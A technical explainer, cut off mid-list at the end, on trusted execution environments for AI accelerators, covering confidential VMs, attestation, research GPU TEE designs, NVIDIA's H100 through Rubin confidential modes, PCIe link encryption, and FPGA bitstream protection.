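# Trusted execution on GPUs, FPGAs and TPUs: how it works, what it costs and how far it scales

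## What a trusted execution environment protects and why accelerators fall outside it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-enforced area of a computer that shields code and data from the machine's operator and from other software on the machine. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. Running the work inside a TEE, a practice called confidential computing, protects the data during this step. Under the definition in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry association called the Confidential Computing Consortium, the protection must rest on hardware and the environment must be attested, meaning that an outsider can check it. Hardware is required because a breach in a lower layer of a system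 can undo the security of every layer above it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties with different interests in a machine learning system. The model owner wants to keep the architecture and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) secret. The data owner sends prompts and receives answers, and wants nobody else to read either. The machine operator, often a cloud company, wants to host the service and be able to assure the other two that it cannot read their secrets. One organisation may fill two of these roles. In the arrangement described in NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the model runs on infrastructure the customer controls, so the model provider has to worry about what the machine's operator can read.

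Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it does not by itself prove that the machine performed the right operations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also judge it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. Plaintext therefore has to exist somewhere in the machine, and its confidentiality depends on who can reach it.

### The path of a prompt on an ordinary machine

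The heavy arithmetic of machine learning runs on accelerators. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, originally built for graphics and now used for general computation. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits the user can rearrange by loading a configuration file. A tensor processing unit (TPU) is Google's own chip for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. A neural processing unit (NPU) is any chip, or part of a chip, designed specifically to run neural networks. In a server, the accelerator is usually separate from the CPU and connects to it through a link such as PCIe, the standard connection between a computer and its add-in devices.

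Suppose a user sends a prompt to a language model on a rented GPU server. The prompt travels over an encrypted connection and reaches the network card as ciphertext. The card writes it to main memory, where the serving software decrypts it. From then on, the server's operator can read it. Cloud customers normally work in virtual machines, and the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical computer among them, can access all their memory.

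The GPU then fetches the prompt from main memory itself, using direct memory access (DMA), and the data crosses the PCIe link unencrypted. Anyone with a probe on that link can copy it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's protected GPUs, cites earlier work that reconstructed deep-learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe buses.

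GPU memory then holds both the prompt and the model weights, which arrived by the same route when the service started. The hypervisor can read this memory too, and debugging features such as memory dumps are another way to read it. The GPU computes the answer and writes it back to main memory by DMA. The operator can read the answer until the server encrypts it to send over the network.

### What a confidential virtual machine guarantees

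A TEE provides confidentiality, meaning that unauthorised parties cannot view data in use, and integrity, meaning that they cannot alter the data or code without detection. A user can therefore trust the result of a computation as well as its secrecy. Hiding the code is optional and often matters little for a hosted model, because the program that loads the model can be public while the weights enter it as encrypted data.

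Cloud providers mostly apply these guarantees to a whole virtual machine at once. In such a confidential virtual machine (CVM), neither the host nor the hypervisor can read or alter the protected memory. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), in *Intel TDX Demystified*, explain how it works:

- When the hypervisor sets up a new CVM, the processor generates an encryption key for that machine alone and never reveals it.
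- Data stays in plaintext inside the processor package. As it leaves for main memory, the memory controller encrypts it in blocks of 64 bytes, and it decrypts each block on return.
- Every block carries a bit that marks it as protected. Software outside TDX's protected mode that tries to read a marked block receives only zeros.

AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP, supported since its third-generation EPYC processors of 2021. A small security processor on the chip manages the keys, again one per virtual machine. A table records the owner of each page of memory, so that a hypervisor cannot corrupt pages, remap them or restore their old contents.

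Under both designs, the hypervisor still starts and stops the CVM and decides how much memory and processor time it gets. In TDX, however, a software module signed by Intel sits between the hypervisor and the CVM and controls how the CVM's private addresses map to physical memory. Customers can benefit from this even if they don't suspect the operator of malice. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao) notes that the host's software presents a large attack surface and that there is value in keeping it out of the trusted computing base (TCB).

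The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For Intel TDX, it consists of the processor, several Intel-signed modules and whatever the customer runs inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM). Intel publishes source code for key modules, but the customer must trust Intel that the signed versions match it.

### Attestation

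Encrypted memory is of little use to a customer who cannot check that it is there. The operator loads the firmware and kernel when a CVM starts, and could load altered ones or run an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential. Attestation lets the customer detect both. At launch, the trusted components compute the launch measurement, which is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the CVM's initial contents. TDX keeps the hash of the firmware and initial configuration in one register, and has four more registers for what loads afterwards, such as the kernel and its start-up options.

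To check the machine, a remote party first sends a fresh random number to the CVM. The TDX module puts that number into a report along with the measurements and the version of the platform's security software. A separate Intel-signed program on the same machine verifies the report and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. The remote party checks the signature, compares the measurements with the values it expects, and confirms that the report contains its random number, which shows that the report isn't an old one being replayed.

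Secrets should be sent only after this check succeeds. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* gives the example of a server that releases the key to an encrypted disk only after the CVM has passed the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply the same idea to model weights. In their reference design, the protected program includes a one-time public key in its signed report. The key server uses that public key to encrypt the key for the weights, so only the program that passed the check can decrypt it.

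Practice has lagged behind this scheme. In *SoK*, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) point out that the launch measurement in SEV-SNP typically covers only the virtual firmware, not the operating system, unless further software adds the kernel's hash. They also surveyed the confidential computing services of the leading clouds and found that every major provider kept control over critical parts of the trusted software, and some intervened in attestation, so customers still have to trust the provider, which the hardware was meant to make unnecessary. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, likewise finds that mature software for tying attestation to the delivery of secrets is lacking, and concludes that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own.

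### Why a GPU differs from a disk or a network card

A basic CVM's protection covers only the CPU package and its encrypted memory. Cheng and colleagues explicitly place peripheral devices and accelerators outside this boundary. The hardware denies these devices access to private memory, so they cannot use ordinary DMA to read or write it.

CVMs work around this with bounce buffers, regions of unprotected memory that both the CVM and the device or host can access. The Linux kernel documentation's *DMA and swiotlb* describes how the CPU copies outgoing data from private memory into the buffer for the device or host to read, and copies incoming data back into private memory after the device or host has written it to the buffer. The kernel does this below the device drivers, so existing drivers work without modification, but each transfer requires an extra copy. Since the operator can read and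 change everything in the buffer, the CVM has to encrypt sensitive data before putting it there.

This is enough for disks and network cards, which can store or forward ciphertext without decrypting it. A GPU has to compute on the data, and Gu and colleagues stress that this requires plaintext in the GPU's own memory while it runs. If the CVM places plaintext in the bounce buffer, the operator can read it there, on the PCIe link and in the GPU. If the CVM places ciphertext there instead, an ordinary GPU has nowhere to decrypt it out of the operator's reach.

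A CVM therefore protects the prompt while it is in the rented server's main memory but leaves it exposed along the rest of its route. The model owner is more exposed than the user, because the weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, while a prompt passes through once.

One remedy is to leave the accelerator unchanged and allow only the CPU's TEE to use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this approach "not airtight", since data still crosses the link to the accelerator unencrypted. It also depends on isolating the accelerator's memory and switching off its debugging features. The alternative is to build a TEE into the accelerator, as NVIDIA did commercially with its H100 GPU. That protects only a single chip, however, and large models run on several GPUs, which exchange data over their own links. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML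 Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only the CPU and GPU packages can be trusted. Under that assumption, an attacker can tap NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, as easily as PCIe.

### The usual threat model

TEE designers broadly agree that the attacker may control all privileged software on the host, including the boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and may have physical access to the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts simple physical attacks as in scope: extracting the contents of memory chips, monitoring a bus, or plugging a hostile device into a port. For GPUs, Gu and colleagues assume the attacker can also manipulate traffic between the CPU and GPU, replace the GPU's firmware, reassign a GPU from one CVM to another, or pull it out of its slot.

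Standard threat models exclude denial of service, because an operator who allocates the processor time and memory can always withhold them. They also exclude attacks that open the chip package to probe the circuits or memory inside. Gu and colleagues argue that the dense packaging of modern GPUs makes such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The consortium also excludes tampering during manufacture, including when the maker puts the secret keys into the chip.

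Sources agree less about side channels, the indirect clues such as timing or power use from which an attacker can infer secret data. Lee and colleagues exclude them, as do Cheng and colleagues for TDX, but Reshetova and Bilbao count them among the ways a host may attack the kernel of a CVM. The consortium bases confidentiality on the assumption that side channels are absent, and it divides the work of preventing them between hardware vendors and software developers. Vendors also differ on whether they defend against an attacker who restores old contents to memory, and TDX has no defence when the attacker does so physically. For these reasons, the consortium says it aims only to make attacks on running code economically or logically unviable, and it concedes that a nation state may judge viability differently.

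### The position in 2024

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) provides a baseline for judging progress on accelerators. It considered TEEs partly as a way for developers to prove to outsiders which code and model they had run. It found that TEEs were widely used on CPUs, but that their application to AI accelerators such as GPUs and TPUs had "so far been limited", with the H100 as the most notable example. It was unclear whether accelerator TEEs could reliably attest to the identity of a particular chip or the data it processed. Too few independent researchers had tested them to establish how secure they were, and they might slow computation too much at the largest scales. The paper also noted that existing implementations "mostly do not support confidential computing across multiple individual accelerators in a cluster".

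## How a GPU is brought inside the protected boundary

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU on the market with its own TEE, but researchers had been publishing designs for GPU TEEs since 2018. These designs differ mainly in where they add the protection, and they help show what NVIDIA chose and which problems it left open.

All of the designs change how software controls a GPU. Normally, an application calls a library such as CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computation on GPUs. The library turns each call into commands that copy data or start a GPU program, and puts them in a queue. The GPU's command processor fetches the commands and passes them to the other units. The device driver, usually part of the operating system, decides which pages of GPU memory each application gets. It records this in page tables, which translate the application's addresses into physical ones. The driver writes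 the page tables and the GPU's control registers through regions of the CPU's address space that are mapped to the GPU. Whoever controls the driver can therefore map a victim's pages into another application and read them without attacking the PCIe link.

### Changing the GPU or changing the path to it

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed taking control of the page tables away from the driver. The driver still chooses which pages to allocate, but it has to send each request to the command processor. The command processor records the owner of every page and rejects any request that would expose a protected page to another application. It also returns an authenticated summary of the new mapping. The application's GPU library, which runs with the application inside a CPU TEE, checks this summary before using the memory.

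To send data, the library encrypts it and has the GPU copy the ciphertext into GPU memory, where a small GPU program checks and decrypts it. This program has to arrive in plaintext, so the library gets a hash of the loaded copy from the command processor and compares it with the expected value.

Graviton needs no changes to the CPU, the GPU's cores or the GPU's memory controller. The customer has to trust the CPU and GPU packages, their firmware and the GPU's memory. On recent server GPUs, this memory is hard to tap because it sits inside the package. Because the memory is trusted, Graviton does not have to encrypt it or check its integrity, which would use up capacity and bandwidth. Graviton does not protect against side channels or denial of service.

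Command processors on existing GPUs are not programmable, so Volos and colleagues emulated the new commands in software on an NVIDIA Titan Black. Compared with the same open-source software without protection, an image classifier ran 17% slower, a program that prices options 26% slower, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, 33% slower. For the 17% figure, they assumed a hardware engine that decrypts commands in about 30 nanoseconds. With the 3 microseconds that decryption took in the emulator, training the same classifier was 53% slower. The prototype also did not run the application in a real CPU TEE, so none of the figures include that overhead. Encryption was slow throughout. Copying 64 MB took 177 milliseconds instead of 11, mostly because the CPU had no instructions for the chosen hash function and the GPU had none for AES, the standard cipher.

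*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents HIX, a system that takes the opposite approach by leaving the GPU unchanged and modifying the CPU side. HIX moves the essential parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an enclave, a protected region inside a single process, built with Intel's older TEE technology, SGX. New processor instructions register the addresses that lead to the GPU, and the CPU's memory management unit lets only this enclave access them. The PCIe root complex, which routes traffic between the CPU and its devices, freezes its routing settings so that the operating system cannot redirect the GPU's traffic.

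HIX requires trust in the CPU, the GPU card and the code in the enclaves. It does not defend against physical attacks. An attacker with special hardware on the PCIe link can inject packets, and one with physical access to the GPU's memory can read the plaintext in it. Jang and colleagues accept this limitation so that the GPU needs no modification, but it means HIX protects against fewer attacks than the usual threat model for TEEs covers.

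The HIX prototype also emulated the new hardware, but connected it to a real GeForce GTX 580. On nine programs from the Rodinia benchmark suite, HIX was on average 26.8% slower than the same open-source GPU software, Gdev, without protection. The worst slowdown was 154%, for a program that sends 256 MB to the GPU and does little computation on it. In simpler tests, adding two matrices took about 2.5 times as long as without protection, while multiplying two matrices with 11,264 rows and columns took only 6.34% longer. Both tests encrypt the same amount of data, but multiplication requires far more arithmetic. The slowdown in every later design that encrypts the link also depends on the ratio of computation to data transfer.

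### Hiding the timing

Neither Graviton nor HIX hides the timing of events on the GPU. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that a host that cannot read an encrypted image can still learn about its content from how long each GPU program takes to process it. The host can measure these times because the GPU signals every completion to the CPU. Hunt and colleagues trained a classifier on the timings alone, and it distinguished images from two ImageNet classes with 78% accuracy. Accuracy fell with more classes but stayed above chance.

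Telekine makes the traffic independent of the data. The application and the GPU library run on the customer's own machine, and the CPU in the cloud only relays encrypted messages to the GPU. The customer's machine sends commands at a fixed rate, using empty commands when there is no work, and sends data in pieces of a fixed size. The customer must trust the GPU and the local machine, but none of the software on the server's CPU. Physical side channels such as power consumption remain exposed, and the customer has to decide whether to disguise the total running time.

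The system requires a GPU TEE with Graviton's functions and a few more. The GPU must accept empty commands, hide completions and clear its queue at a steady rate however long each program runs. It must also prevent leaks between tenants, most simply by never running two tenants' work at once. Training three image-recognition models was 10–22% slower than on an unprotected machine with a local GPU. Inference in batches of 64 images, over a connection from Austin to a data centre in Dallas, was 0–8% slower.

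### Leaving the hardware alone

New hardware takes years to reach data centres, so some groups tried to do without it. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, check each GPU program before it runs. Their validator reads the compiled program and works out which addresses every instruction can reach. Suppose a program fills an array of 4-byte numbers, using G blocks of D threads each, and thread *l* of block *g* writes to this address:

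base + 4 × (D × *g* + *l*)

Since *g* is at most G − 1 and *l* at most D − 1, the last number starts at base + 4 × (D × G − 1). The validator can prove from this address alone that no thread writes outside the array. Well-optimised GPU programs mostly access memory in such regular patterns. When the validator cannot prove that an access is safe, the program needs an extra check at run time. Inference with the language model BERT needed no such checks.

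Two monitors enforce the result. One runs inside the application's CVM, lets only validated programs start and encrypts outgoing data. The other runs beneath the operating system that hosts the GPU driver and stops the driver from mapping one application's private page into another. The customer has to trust the monitors, the validator, the CPU's TEE, and the GPU and its memory, but not the operating system, the driver or the compiler. This makes the TCB 18 times smaller than in a Linux-based system. Side channels and denial of service are again out of scope.

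Mai and colleagues built the prototype on an AMD consumer GPU, the RX 6900 XT, and report an overhead of about 2% on BERT and on NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Honeycomb is not quite a software-only design, because it assumes a trusted path between CPU and GPU. The prototype uses SEV-TIO, AMD's hardware support for trusted devices, to provide this path. Mai and colleagues suggest a server that detects physical tampering as an alternative.

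Two other designs also start from SGX. According to Gu and colleagues, SAGE uses an SGX enclave as a local verifier to establish that the GPU can be trusted. Wu, Tian and Kim's *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* presents a design that likewise requires no change to existing hardware.

StrongBox is a GPU TEE for Arm endpoint devices, and CAGE adds GPU support to Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, Arm's counterpart to TDX and SEV-SNP. Phone GPUs usually share main memory with the CPU. Graviton's assumption that attackers cannot reach GPU memory does not hold for GPUs that share memory this way, and Honeycomb excludes them.

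### From film protection to the H100

NVIDIA could change its own hardware and build on a mechanism its GPUs already had for playing copy-protected films. The GPU sets aside an area of memory for decrypted frames, which the display engine may read and send to the screen. If any other engine reads from this area and then tries to write outside it, it causes a fault.

NVIDIA built a proof of concept on the same principle, called Ampere Protected Memory, for the Ampere generation of GPUs that preceded Hopper. Only one security processor could move data out of the protected area, and it encrypted the data first. The design kept data confidential, but it did not keep code confidential or protect the integrity of either. Microsoft tried it with selected customers on Azure.

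The H100, the first Hopper GPU, added the missing features, although NVIDIA's confidential computing team requested them late in the chip's development. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the goals were to prevent the host from reading or altering code and data, and to prevent probes on buses such as PCIe from revealing anything. NVIDIA also wanted existing CUDA programs to run unchanged. Confidential computing on the H100 entered early access in July 2023 and general access in February 2024.

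In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a compute protected region, and a small part stays unprotected. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks that engine from all other memory. Data can leave the region only through engines that encrypt it.

NVIDIA has published little about the components that enforce this. Gu and colleagues reconstructed them by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls made by the closed-source ones and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could not observe the firmware inside the GPU, so their account is partly inference. It centres on four types of engine:

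- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that the GSP will run.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU and manages its resources. It can encrypt and decrypt, and it communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel driver in the CVM.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected region, verifies signed commands and wipes memory. It can decrypt data but not encrypt it.
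- The copy engines move bulk data in and out, with AES hardware for both directions.

NVIDIA's statements conflict on which engine switches on confidential mode and performs attestation. NVIDIA named the FSP in a 2023 conference talk but SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security because both engines are inside the trusted boundary.

### How the H100 starts in confidential mode

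The GPU has to reach a trustworthy state even though the host controls the power, the slot and the files on disk. It does so in six steps:

1. The operator sets a bit in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. The setting takes effect only after a reset, which also wipes the GPU's memory and registers.
2. The FSP boots. Read-only code in the chip checks the signature on its firmware, and some boards have a separate security chip that checks it too.
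3. NVIDIA's driver in the CVM places the GSP's firmware in unprotected memory and sends its address, hashes and signatures to the FSP. The FSP copies the first part into the GPU, verifies it and lets it run. That part loads and verifies the rest.
4. The GSP starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer. This happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not follow it.
5. The driver and the GSP open an encrypted session and derive keys from it.
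6. The customer's software checks a signed report on the GPU's identity and firmware, and then marks the GPU as ready. CUDA programs cannot run before that.

The host could tamper with the firmware in step 3 while it is in unprotected memory, but the GPU verifies its own copy and rejects it if it lacks a valid NVIDIA signature.

The session in step 5 uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol by which a host authenticates a device and agrees on session keys with it. The GPU proves its identity using a private key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture, with certificates that lead back to NVIDIA. The driver and the GPU establish the session keys through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each side generates a secret number, sends the other a value calculated from it, and combines its secret with the value it receives. Both get the same result, but an eavesdropper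 who sees only the two transmitted values cannot feasibly calculate it.

From this shared secret the two sides derive 44 keys, which Gu and colleagues traced to the engines that use them:

| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands, small memory transfers and fault reports | 6 |
| SEC2 | Signed or encrypted commands, including those that wipe memory | 6 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data, with separate keys for eight engines, two directions, and user and kernel software | 32 |

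The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Along with the ciphertext, it produces an authentication tag, a short value that the receiver recalculates to detect any change. Each message uses a 96-bit number, the initialisation vector, which must not repeat under the same key. The sender and the receiver each track it with their own counter. If an attacker records message *n* and sends it again, the receiver's counter has already advanced to *n* + 1, so the tags do not match and decryption fails.

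### The register firewall

In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the CPU's direct access to the protected region of the GPU's memory and to most control registers. Without it, the host could read the data in that memory even though the link is encrypted. The firewall leaves a few registers open so that the host can still manage the card.

NVIDIA has not published a list of the registers that stay open in confidential mode, so Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire 16 MB register window in about 4.2 million 4-byte reads, first in normal mode and then in confidential mode. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02% (1,042 fields). In confidential mode 99.78% returned zero, so an attacker cannot tell a hidden register from one that doesn't exist. It is not known what the remaining non-zero fields reveal, and Gu and colleagues call on NVIDIA to explain them.

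NVIDIA also closed several other routes. Servers contain a small management computer with its own network connection, through which technicians can inspect the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode this computer can read only anonymous information about the card's health. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Developers can turn the counters back on in a special mode, but the attestation report shows that they have done so.

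### How commands and data reach the GPU

Like other devices, the H100 exchanges data with a CVM through bounce buffers, so protection depends on what each piece of software encrypts before placing it there. Gu and colleagues found six data paths with different formats and keys. They attribute this variety to NVIDIA adding encryption to existing mechanisms one at a time to preserve compatibility.

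The driver encrypts the content of each command to the GSP and writes it to a queue in the bounce buffer. The GSP checks and decrypts the command, then returns an encrypted status. The headers and the pointers that mark the next entry stay in plaintext. A host could use them to follow the driver's activity, and it might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting this metadata too.

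The driver also uses the GSP for small memory transfers, because the firewall blocks the direct route. Gu and colleagues counted 4,394 such transfers over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so a host that watches the command queue may be able to infer a transfer's size. Telekine's fixed-rate traffic would remove this kind of signal, but NVIDIA's design has no equivalent.

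Model weights, prompts and GPU program code reach the GPU through bulk copies. The CPU encrypts them inside the CVM and writes the ciphertext to a bounce buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext by DMA, decrypts and authenticates it, and places the data in the protected region. Results return the same way, with the copy engine encrypting them and the CPU decrypting them. The H100 has AES hardware on the GPU, unlike Graviton's prototype, so the CPU is the bottleneck.

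Smaller items, such as the arguments of a GPU program, normally travel in plaintext through a window on the PCIe link, which would expose them in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues suppose that in this mode the GPU instead fetches them in encrypted form, possibly through SEC2. They saw the CUDA software obtain keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but the software is closed-source and they could not confirm that the transfer works this way.

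CUDA's unified memory gives the CPU and GPU a common address space, and a driver moves pages to wherever a program needs them. Normally, the driver writes commands for a copy engine into a queue in shared memory, then advances a pointer to signal that they are ready. Because the host could tamper with both the commands and the pointer, NVIDIA moved the queues and pointers into the protected region. The driver cannot reach them there, so it has to start work indirectly.

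When the GPU starts up, the driver sends SEC2 signed commands that create 16 launch channels inside the protected region. Each has a partner channel that tracks its progress. To run a task, the driver encrypts the task and a set of launch instructions and puts both in the bounce buffer. The launch channel then alternates between two entries. The first is a fixed command that decrypts the launch instructions into protected memory. The second is those instructions, which decrypt the task and start it on another copy engine. Finally, the partner channel advances the launch channel by two entries, so the next task also begins with the fixed command.

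SEC2's own queue is the weak spot because its pointers and completion signals stay unprotected in shared memory. An attacker could point SEC2 at a different set of commands, but SEC2 would still reject any command without a valid signature. Gu and colleagues therefore judge that this weakness only partly undermines integrity.

**Memory wiping and faults.** When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite the contents with zeros. The host can read these commands but not change them. However, it can forge the completion signal, because SEC2 cannot encrypt what it sends back. Memory fault reports are better protected because the GSP encrypts them before they leave the GPU.

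Gu and colleagues found that mostly metadata and timing are exposed. They found no path that leaks the weights or prompts themselves, but they could not determine whether CUDA's own transfers leak them, because the software is closed.

### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

The Hopper-generation H100 stores plaintext in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), unlike CPU TEEs, which encrypt main memory. Descriptions of confidential GPUs often obscure this difference. Only the firewall and access rules keep others out of the H100's memory. NVIDIA's reasoning, like Graviton's, is that the memory sits inside the GPU's package, where common tools for tapping a bus cannot reach it. Because the memory is not encrypted, computation and memory access run at full speed.

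Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, probably also holds plaintext in its HBM, though the documents on it are less explicit. Nertney and Mandakolathur's description of Blackwell's additions covers encryption on the links and does not mention memory encryption. They do mention keys used to "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but that sentence covers both generations, and Hopper's memory is not encrypted. The phrase more likely refers to the keys for data travelling between the two memories.

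On its product page for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states" but does not name the method. Access control alone would fit that description, so we can't conclude from it that Rubin encrypts its memory.

The answer matters most for another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose GDDR7 memory chips are soldered to the circuit board outside the GPU's package. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 list the server edition as supported in confidential mode. The argument for leaving HBM in plaintext does not apply to this card, so a customer worried about physical attacks would need an explicit answer from NVIDIA.

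### What changed with Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell keeps Hopper's basic design and extends the protection to the links. On Hopper, data between GPUs crosses NVLink unencrypted even when all eight GPUs of a server belong to one CVM. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the HGX B200 and B300 systems encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. Blackwell also includes hardware to encrypt the PCIe link. SEC2 seems to be taking over work from the FSP, because Gu and colleagues found driver code that lets SEC2 start the GSP from Blackwell onwards.

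A Blackwell GPU does not necessarily support confidential computing. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* says that the DGX Spark, a small computer with a Blackwell GPU, does not support it.

Rubin expands the protected unit from a server to a rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain containing 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs and the connections between them.

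NVIDIA now also offers a mode called Confidential Bare Metal, in which the customer controls a whole dedicated machine with no CVM. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the infrastructure's owner is outside the trust boundary, but the customer's own host software and administrators are inside it. This suits an AI developer that rents entire machines and wants to keep its weights from the data centre's owner. Without a CVM, the model is not protected from privileged host software, so a flaw in the host's operating system could expose it.

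### Replacing bounce buffers with direct access

With bounce buffers, the CPU has to encrypt, decrypt and copy all the data in software, and programmers have to decide separately for each data path what to protect, which is how metadata was left in plaintext. The planned replacement lets the GPU access the CVM's private memory and moves the encryption into the hardware at each end of the link. It combines SPDM with two standards for PCIe devices.

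With Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), the hardware encrypts each packet on the PCIe link and adds a tag that reveals tampering, so an attacker probing the link sees only ciphertext and cannot inject packets. IDE alone does not determine which virtual machine a device may serve.

That is the task of the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which governs how a device joins a CVM and leaves it. A trusted security manager on the CPU side works with a counterpart inside the device. Adding a GPU takes roughly these steps:

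1. The host contacts the GPU's security manager over SPDM, and the CPU's security manager verifies the GPU's identity and firmware measurements.
2. The two sides set up IDE keys for the link, and the GPU locks its configuration so that the host can no longer change it.
3. The CVM receives the evidence and decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. The GPU can then read and write the CVM's private memory by DMA. Its packets carry a mark, the T-bit, that identifies them as trusted traffic.

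The CPU has to enforce the last step, which gives the GPU access to private memory. In Intel's TDX Connect, the TDX module controls how the GPU's requests map to private memory, and the IOMMU, which checks devices' memory accesses, applies those mappings. In AMD's SEV-TIO, the IOMMU keeps a table of each device's security attributes, and a device gains access to private memory only after the CVM has accepted it. The CPU and GPU both need hardware that supports this step, and any PCIe switch between them has to pass IDE traffic through.

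Direct access through TDISP also makes the GPU part of the CVM's TCB, which the customer has to trust. A GPU with compromised firmware could then reach any private memory that the CPU's mappings allow, whereas with bounce buffers it can reach only what the CVM has put in the buffer or sent to it. This makes the check in step 3 more important than it is today.

NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether direct access is available. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one place as an option on Blackwell with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, and in another as a future feature. The release notes are clearer, and those for driver version 580, from August 2025, list the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 with a bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues report that, according to the version 590 notes, Hopper and Blackwell both still support only encrypted transfers through such buffers. Linux added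 initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow in later releases.

A Blackwell GPU has the hardware for direct access, but with driver 590 it still exchanges data with a CVM the same way an H100 does. NVIDIA's performance tests of the B300 used the newer driver 595, but the host ran Linux 6.17, so they probably relied on bounce buffers too.

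## Protected execution on FPGAs

NVIDIA built the H100's TEE into the chip, so every customer gets the same protective circuits, whereas an FPGA leaves the factory with no fixed function. It contains many lookup tables (LUTs, tiny memories that each implement a small logic function), registers and blocks of memory. A file called the bitstream sets the contents of these parts and the connections between them. A customer who rents an FPGA therefore supplies both the circuit and the data, and both need protection. An operator could make the accelerator leak or falsify data by altering the bitstream, or could copy the design and extract any keys in it by reading the file.

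Cloud providers also keep part of the chip for themselves. In its F2 servers, AWS divides each FPGA into custom logic, which is the customer's design, and a shell, which is AWS's own logic for managing the system. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) compares the shell to an operating system. It runs all the time, stops faulty designs from damaging the chip, and carries the accelerator's traffic to the host and to the FPGA's memory. A customer who distrusts the provider therefore has to distrust the shell too. *Salus* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that TDISP, the standard for assigning a PCIe device to a CVM, makes no provision for a malicious shell.

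### Why ordinary bitstream encryption is not enough

FPGA vendors have long offered bitstream encryption for defence and networking equipment. The developer stores an AES key on the chip, in one-time fuses or battery-backed memory, and encrypts the bitstream with that key. A security processor on the chip decrypts the bitstream as it loads and can also check the developer's signature.

This scheme assumes that a single developer handles the chip in a secure place before shipping it. In a cloud, the provider owns the chip, and the developer and the data owner may be two other organisations that never handle it. A shared AES key also cannot prove the chip's identity to outsiders. For that, the chip needs its own private key and a matching public key that anyone can use to verify its identity. Zhao and colleagues note that current FPGAs have no hardware support for such a private key, and the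 designs below differ mainly in how they compensate for this.

### Loading a customer's design

ShEF shows the whole sequence most clearly because it does not rely on a CPU TEE. Its attacker controls all software on the host, controls the shell, and has physical access to the machine. Loading a design takes seven steps:

1. The manufacturer burns an AES key into each chip. It puts a private key into the security processor's firmware, encrypts that firmware with the AES key, and publishes the matching public key.
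2. The developer compiles the accelerator, encrypts the bitstream and distributes it.
3. When the FPGA starts, the security processor decrypts its firmware. The firmware hashes a small program, the Security Kernel, and starts it on a separate processor inside the chip. It also creates an attestation key that is tied to this chip and this version of the kernel.
4. The developer's server sends a random number. The Security Kernel hashes the encrypted bitstream and returns a signed report with that hash, its own hash and the random number.
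5. The server checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturer and that the hashes match the expected values. Only then does it send the key to the bitstream, over an encrypted session.
6. The Security Kernel decrypts the bitstream in on-chip memory and loads it next to the shell. It keeps running afterwards and monitors the debugging and programming ports.
7. The data owner encrypts a data key so that only the accelerator can recover it. A program on the untrusted CPU passes this key and the encrypted data to the FPGA, and passes encrypted results back.

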